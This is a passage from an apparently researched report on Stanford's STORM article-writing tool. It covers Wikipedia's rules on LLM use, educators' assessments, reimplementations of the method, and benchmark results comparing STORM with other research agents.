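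Research and outlining are still allowed. Wikipedia's information page on large language models, which explains the rules but isn't one of them, says the ban "does not cover indirect use". Editors may ask an LLM for article ideas, an outline or criticism of existing text. The page warns that the answers are unreliable and tells editors to get to know the available sources for themselves. The page doesn't specifically mention using an LLM to find sources, but the guideline doesn't forbid it.

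In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) reported that the ban was still in force, though the headline makes it sound broader than it is. Editors can still use STORM to outline a topic and find sources, then read those sources and write the article themselves. They can't paste in STORM's text, even if every citation is correct, and the information page advises against putting raw output into a draft to fix later. If someone does add it, other editors can propose deleting it without first finding a specific error.

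The present rule permits most of what the ten editors endorsed in the lab's study. The questionnaire's examples of pre-writing were collecting sources, outlining and drafting, but the rule requires editors to do the drafting themselves.

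## Who took up the tools in teaching, software and research?

Researchers took up STORM more visibly than teachers or software companies did. Outside groups were still comparing new systems with it in August 2026, and at least one built its own system on the lab's code. A few developers rebuilt STORM from the published paper. In teaching, there are only a handful of personal accounts, all about STORM, and nobody seems to have published a controlled study of how either tool affects students' learning.

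### What educators tried and advised

A Western Washington University blog post objects that STORM takes a prompt of 20 words or fewer and then asks all the questions itself, which "removes the writer altogether from correcting or asking more questions". With ChatGPT, by contrast, a student usually has to go back and forth to get a long piece of writing, and may learn something in the process. The post is probably from early 2025, since its unnamed author had recently written about DeepSeek's R1 model.

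The author gave STORM a topic that mixed neurological connections with pop culture, to see what sources it would choose. The author found the resulting article "pretty compelling" and closer to academic writing than ChatGPT's usual output. The sources looked fairly academic too, but the author never saw STORM cite a journal article. In the post, the author suggests using STORM for preliminary research if the university's honesty policy allows it and the student cites the tool, but "wouldn't risk a final dissertation grade on its output".

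Co-STORM partly addresses this objection, because the user can join the discussion and steer it. The author couldn't try it because it was down. But taking part is optional, so a student in a hurry can let the simulated experts talk and collect the report at the end.

In *STORM: Teaching With The Stanford-Designed AI System*, the journalist Erik Ofgang, who teaches writing at Western Connecticut State University, called STORM one of the most useful AI products around, mainly because it found sources that would have taken a long time to find by hand. Ofgang recommended it to educators for their own research but had not used it with students because of the usual privacy concerns about AI tools.

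Ofgang complained that the articles followed a formula, in which something was wonderful but "not without its challenges", and that STORM was hard to keep to a narrow request. When Ofgang asked it to summarise only randomised controlled trials of AI chatbots in education, it instead wrote an overview of the advantages and difficulties of running such trials.

Trevelyan (2025), in *STORM at Stanford*, had the same trouble and judged STORM much more harshly. Trevelyan studies what engineers do at work and has found it quite different from what universities teach them. STORM answered the first two prompts with the popular view of engineering as design, problem-solving and communication, in almost the same words in places. One citation, for the importance of communication, led to a recruitment agency's site. For the third prompt, "ethnographic studies of engineers at work", STORM found only one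 study, which was 25 years old, and gave the wrong link to it.

Trevelyan's answer to whether this would help someone starting out in research was "Absolutely no," because a supervisor who knew the subject would see through it. Trevelyan later asked Claude for a review of the same ethnographic research and rated it 7 out of 10 as a student's literature review, although Google Scholar still found far more. Trevelyan is hardly neutral, having called AI "artificial incompetence", but the recruitment agency is the kind of source that STORM's filter lets through.

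These accounts are more consistent than they look. Ofgang was delighted with STORM on subjects that were new to him, but on AI tutors, which he had written about, he found its article more positive than the research justified. Trevelyan tested it only on his own specialism. STORM seems good at giving newcomers an overview but bad at finding a particular body of research, and newcomers are the least able to notice what is missing.

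This is probably because STORM searches the general web and has no step that separates studies from web pages about studies. In DataSTORM, Liu and colleagues likewise use Co-STORM only for broad coverage of a topic.

VIPS's *Stanford STORM*, a page on an engineering college's learning site, is a listing and doesn't reflect a trial like these. It describes the tool, gives its status as "stable" and names the services it works with.

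### Who rebuilt STORM, and from what?

LangChain, a company that makes tools for building LLM applications, had a working version of STORM before the lab released its own code on 24 March 2024. Bayer dates this version to February. In their notes, the Taiwanese developer ihower dates LangChain's announcements to 15 March and the first announcement of STORM itself to 27 February, so the March date seems more likely.

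LangChain's programmers worked from the STORM preprint, which described each step and included the prompts. Their tutorial, *Web Research (STORM)*, credits Shao and colleagues and keeps STORM's main stages. In its example, the simulated editors have names such as AliceResearcher and EveEthicist.

LangChain's version of STORM shows the model the summaries and categories of related Wikipedia articles instead of their tables of contents. It also omits the source filter, the part of STORM that followed Wikipedia's rules, so its search step passes on whatever the search engine returns.

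The episode shows that STORM's spread depended little on its code. The useful part was a sequence of prompts, which anyone with the paper, an LLM and a search engine could rebuild. Someone who learned the method from LangChain would not have needed to star or fork the lab's repository, so the GitHub figures don't count this kind of use.

GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent, borrowed even more loosely. In *How to Build the Ultimate Research Multi-Agent Assistant*, its creator, Elovic, described a new multi-agent version as "inspired by the recent STORM paper". The new version's seven agents have jobs like those in a publishing house, including chief editor, reviewer, reviser and publisher. Like STORM, it does some initial research, plans an outline and then works on the sections in parallel. But the agents don't take different perspectives on the topic or interview each other. Elovic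 added a loop in which the reviewer sends a draft back until it meets a set of guidelines, although the settings in his example turn this off.

The credit covers only the multi-agent version. GPT Researcher's documentation traces the main program to a different paper, on a method called Plan-and-Solve, and the project was already about a year old when Elovic wrote. *ViDR* (2026), a paper on a newer research agent, presents GPT Researcher as a development of STORM's idea, which is therefore only partly right. The link may also explain why Buntz ran GPT Researcher in an article about STORM, though that is a guess.

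Smaller projects have also adapted the method. Agent Patterns' *STORM Agent Pattern* documents a Python library that offers STORM as a ready-made component for other programs. The library has four default perspectives (expert, practitioner, researcher and critic), whereas the original STORM works out new ones for each topic. According to ihower, the database company Weaviate used STORM to write blog posts.

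None of STORM's roughly 3,000 forks seems to have become a well-known product. The best-documented reuse of the code by outsiders is OmniThink, a research project.

### What happened when other researchers tested STORM?

Researchers at Zhejiang University and Alibaba built *OmniThink* on STORM and tried to outperform the original (Xi, Yin and colleagues, 2025). They thought STORM's articles were too repetitive. In an article about AlphaFold, for example, the fact that DeepMind had developed it appeared several times.

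OmniThink replaces STORM's simulated conversations with a growing tree of subtopics. It starts with a search on the topic. The LLM then decides whether each branch needs more research, and if so, the program adds narrower subtopics and searches for those. After each round, the LLM condenses its findings into running notes that guide the next round. The program stops when the LLM has enough material or the tree reaches a maximum depth. It then writes the sections in parallel and removes repetition, as STORM does.

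Xi and colleagues tested the systems on WildSeek, the lab's dataset of real users' requests. Prometheus 2, an open model trained to grade text, scored each article from 0 to 5 on four qualities. These are the results with GPT-4o doing the writing:

| System | Relevance | Breadth | Depth | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 4.65 | 4.55 | 4.59 | 4.22 |
| STORM | 4.34 | 4.21 | 4.21 | 3.80 |
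| Co-STORM | 4.37 | 4.66 | 4.65 | 3.89 |
| OmniThink | 4.77 | 4.71 | 4.66 | 4.31 |

OmniThink did best, but more surprisingly, plain RAG beat STORM on all four qualities. It did so again with o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, two of the other three models. STORM was slightly ahead on most qualities only with the third, Qwen-Plus. If this is right, the conversations that helped so much in the lab's experiments did little for newer models, or even made their results worse.

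There are reasons to doubt the result, though. Xi and colleagues report that their copy of STORM retrieved an average of 16.56 different web pages per article, while OmniThink retrieved 120.63. In the lab's own experiments, STORM retrieved 99.83. The settings or the search engine must have differed a great deal, and STORM was probably working with much less material than its designers intended. The grading model also received no reference lists and fewer than 2,000 words of each article, so it could hardly reward long, well-sourced reports.

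Co-STORM was at a different disadvantage because Xi and colleagues ran it without a human participant, or even a simulated one, which removed its defining feature. They also had 15 volunteers compare its articles with OmniThink's on 20 topics. The volunteers gave OmniThink higher average scores on all four qualities but judged about 30% of the articles equally good. The grading model had given OmniThink an 11% lead on novelty, but the volunteers saw hardly any difference.

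The version of the code also affects the scores. *Beyond Outlining* (2025) compares two releases of STORM, both running GPT-4o, because the original release depends on models that are now outdated. The newer release scored 4.21 for novelty and the older one 3.91. This 0.3 difference is more than half of OmniThink's lead over STORM in the table, although the two tests may not be strictly comparable.

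Another Stanford lab, working with researchers at Berkeley, set a harder test. In *DeepScholar-Bench*, Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave each system the abstract of a recent research paper and asked it to write the "related work" section, which explains how the paper fits into earlier research. They used 63 papers and let the systems search only the arXiv preprint archive, excluding anything newer than the paper in question. The overall score combines seven measures, and this table shows two of them along with some of the main results.

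| System | Model | Important references found | Sentences fully supported by sources | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | Llama 4 Scout | 0.3% | 58.6% | 0.073 |
| Search agent | Llama 4 Scout | 6.0% | 36.8% | 0.135 |
| DeepScholar-ref | Llama 4 Scout | 10.3% | 85.1% | 0.195 |
| Search agent | o3 | 16.5% | 49.5% | 0.287 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | o3-deep-research | 18.7% | 13.8% | 0.309 |

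STORM found almost none of the important references, much the same failure that Trevelyan described. A basic search agent using the same model found 20 times as many. STORM's share of fully supported sentences was more than four times OpenAI's, but only 23.8% of its individual citations supported a claim in their sentence, compared with 39.9% of OpenAI's.

The overall score is the geometric mean of seven scores (the seventh root of their product), so one score near zero lowers it sharply. If STORM had found 6.0% of the important references, as the search agent did, its overall score would have been about 0.11, still below the search agent's 0.135. The missing references therefore explain most, but not all, of the gap between the two systems.

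OpenAI's overall score is about four times STORM's, but that gap reflects both the design of the system and the strength of its model. Switching the search agent from Llama 4 Scout to o3 more than doubled its score and brought it close to OpenAI's product. Design still matters, since systems running Llama 4 Scout scored between 0.042 and 0.195. The highest of those scores went to DeepScholar-ref, which Patel and colleagues built themselves.

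Several other groups have used STORM or its data less extensively. *Hierarchical Memory Organization for Wikipedia Generation* (2025) uses STORM as one of its two main baselines for comparison. *RAPID* (2025) compares its method with both STORM and Co-STORM, and updates FreshWiki with articles that editors revised in 2024, because newer models may have been trained on the original articles. *Wyvern* (August 2026) still includes STORM among its three baselines, with the open model DeepSeek-V3 in place of OpenAI's models.

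The reason for that substitution is that companies keep updating their models, so a later researcher may be unable to repeat a comparison with a commercial product. STORM's code is free, works with many models and has barely changed since 2025. The lack of updates is a nuisance for users but makes STORM convenient as a baseline, which helps explain why it has lasted so long in this role. These papers are poor evidence that anyone uses STORM for their own research, because the researchers ran it to show that their own systems performed better.

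WikiChat has no comparable role in this work. Neither Xi and colleagues nor Patel and colleagues tested it, probably because it doesn't write reports.

### Did STORM influence commercial deep research?

Rao and colleagues call STORM "a direct academic precursor to commercial deep research agents". This is fair as a description of timing, as STORM came out months before Google's and OpenAI's products and did a similar job. But neither company appears to have credited STORM, and both could easily have arrived at the same idea independently, since people have long written reports by searching, outlining and then writing.

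LangChain and GPT Researcher both name the STORM paper in their own documentation. An article by The Decoder found STORM "reminiscent of Perplexity Pages", a commercial tool that also generates articles, but that resemblance does not show whether one influenced the other.

Commercial systems now compete at writing Wikipedia-style articles, the task the lab intended for STORM. *Wiki Live Challenge* (2026) tests deep research agents on writing expert-level Wikipedia articles, using 39 criteria derived from Wikipedia's standards for "good articles". Google's Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research and a LangChain agent running GPT-5 scored highest on writing. An open framework can evidently keep up with a commercial product if it has a strong enough model, which suggests that the models people run STORM with are at least part of why it seems dated.

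Citation quality is harder to compare. Rao and colleagues mention an earlier benchmark in which OpenAI's Deep Research had a citation accuracy of 78% and Claude with search 94%. Patel and colleagues measured something very similar and got about 40% for OpenAI's product. Because results depend so much on the test, STORM's citation recall of 84.83% in the lab's own experiments can't be ranked against those figures.

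### The Public AI Assistant and its partners

The lab also tried to recruit users and partners directly. On 13 and 14 February 2025 it held an invitation-only workshop, partly streamed online, on what it called World Wide Knowledge. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, said this would be a 21st-century public library on the internet, free and without advertising, with factual, well-referenced information in any language. HAI and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation sponsored the workshop. Lam chaired it with Lila Tretikov, a former head of the Wikimedia Foundation who had become a partner at a venture capital firm.

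The event centred on a pilot of the Public AI Assistant, the wider project that the lab said had 200,000 users. The pilot's listed partners were Wikimedia, Columbia's journalism school, Northwestern University, Stanford's Center for African Studies and Big Local News, a Stanford project that helps journalists work with data. The event page doesn't explain what each partner contributed, or whether "Wikimedia" means the Foundation or some of its volunteers.

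The most concrete uses were searches of Wikidata and of US campaign finance records, which the lab also offered through the Knight Election Hub, a service for journalists covering elections. Searching structured data is different from writing a STORM report, so the partnerships are not evidence that Columbia or Northwestern had adopted STORM.

The page also credits the assistant with "revisions to African History" and with investigative reports, but it names none of them. The claims may have come from the organising committee, which included Trevor Getz, a historian of Africa at San Francisco State University, and Cheryl Phillips, who directs Big Local News. Both were well placed to know of such work, but they were also helping to promote the project.

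On the second day, anyone could attend a tutorial on contributing sources and building new assistants with the lab's Genie software. Invited guests met separately to discuss funding and collaboration. The organisers wrote the page before the event, so it doesn't record whether that meeting raised any money.
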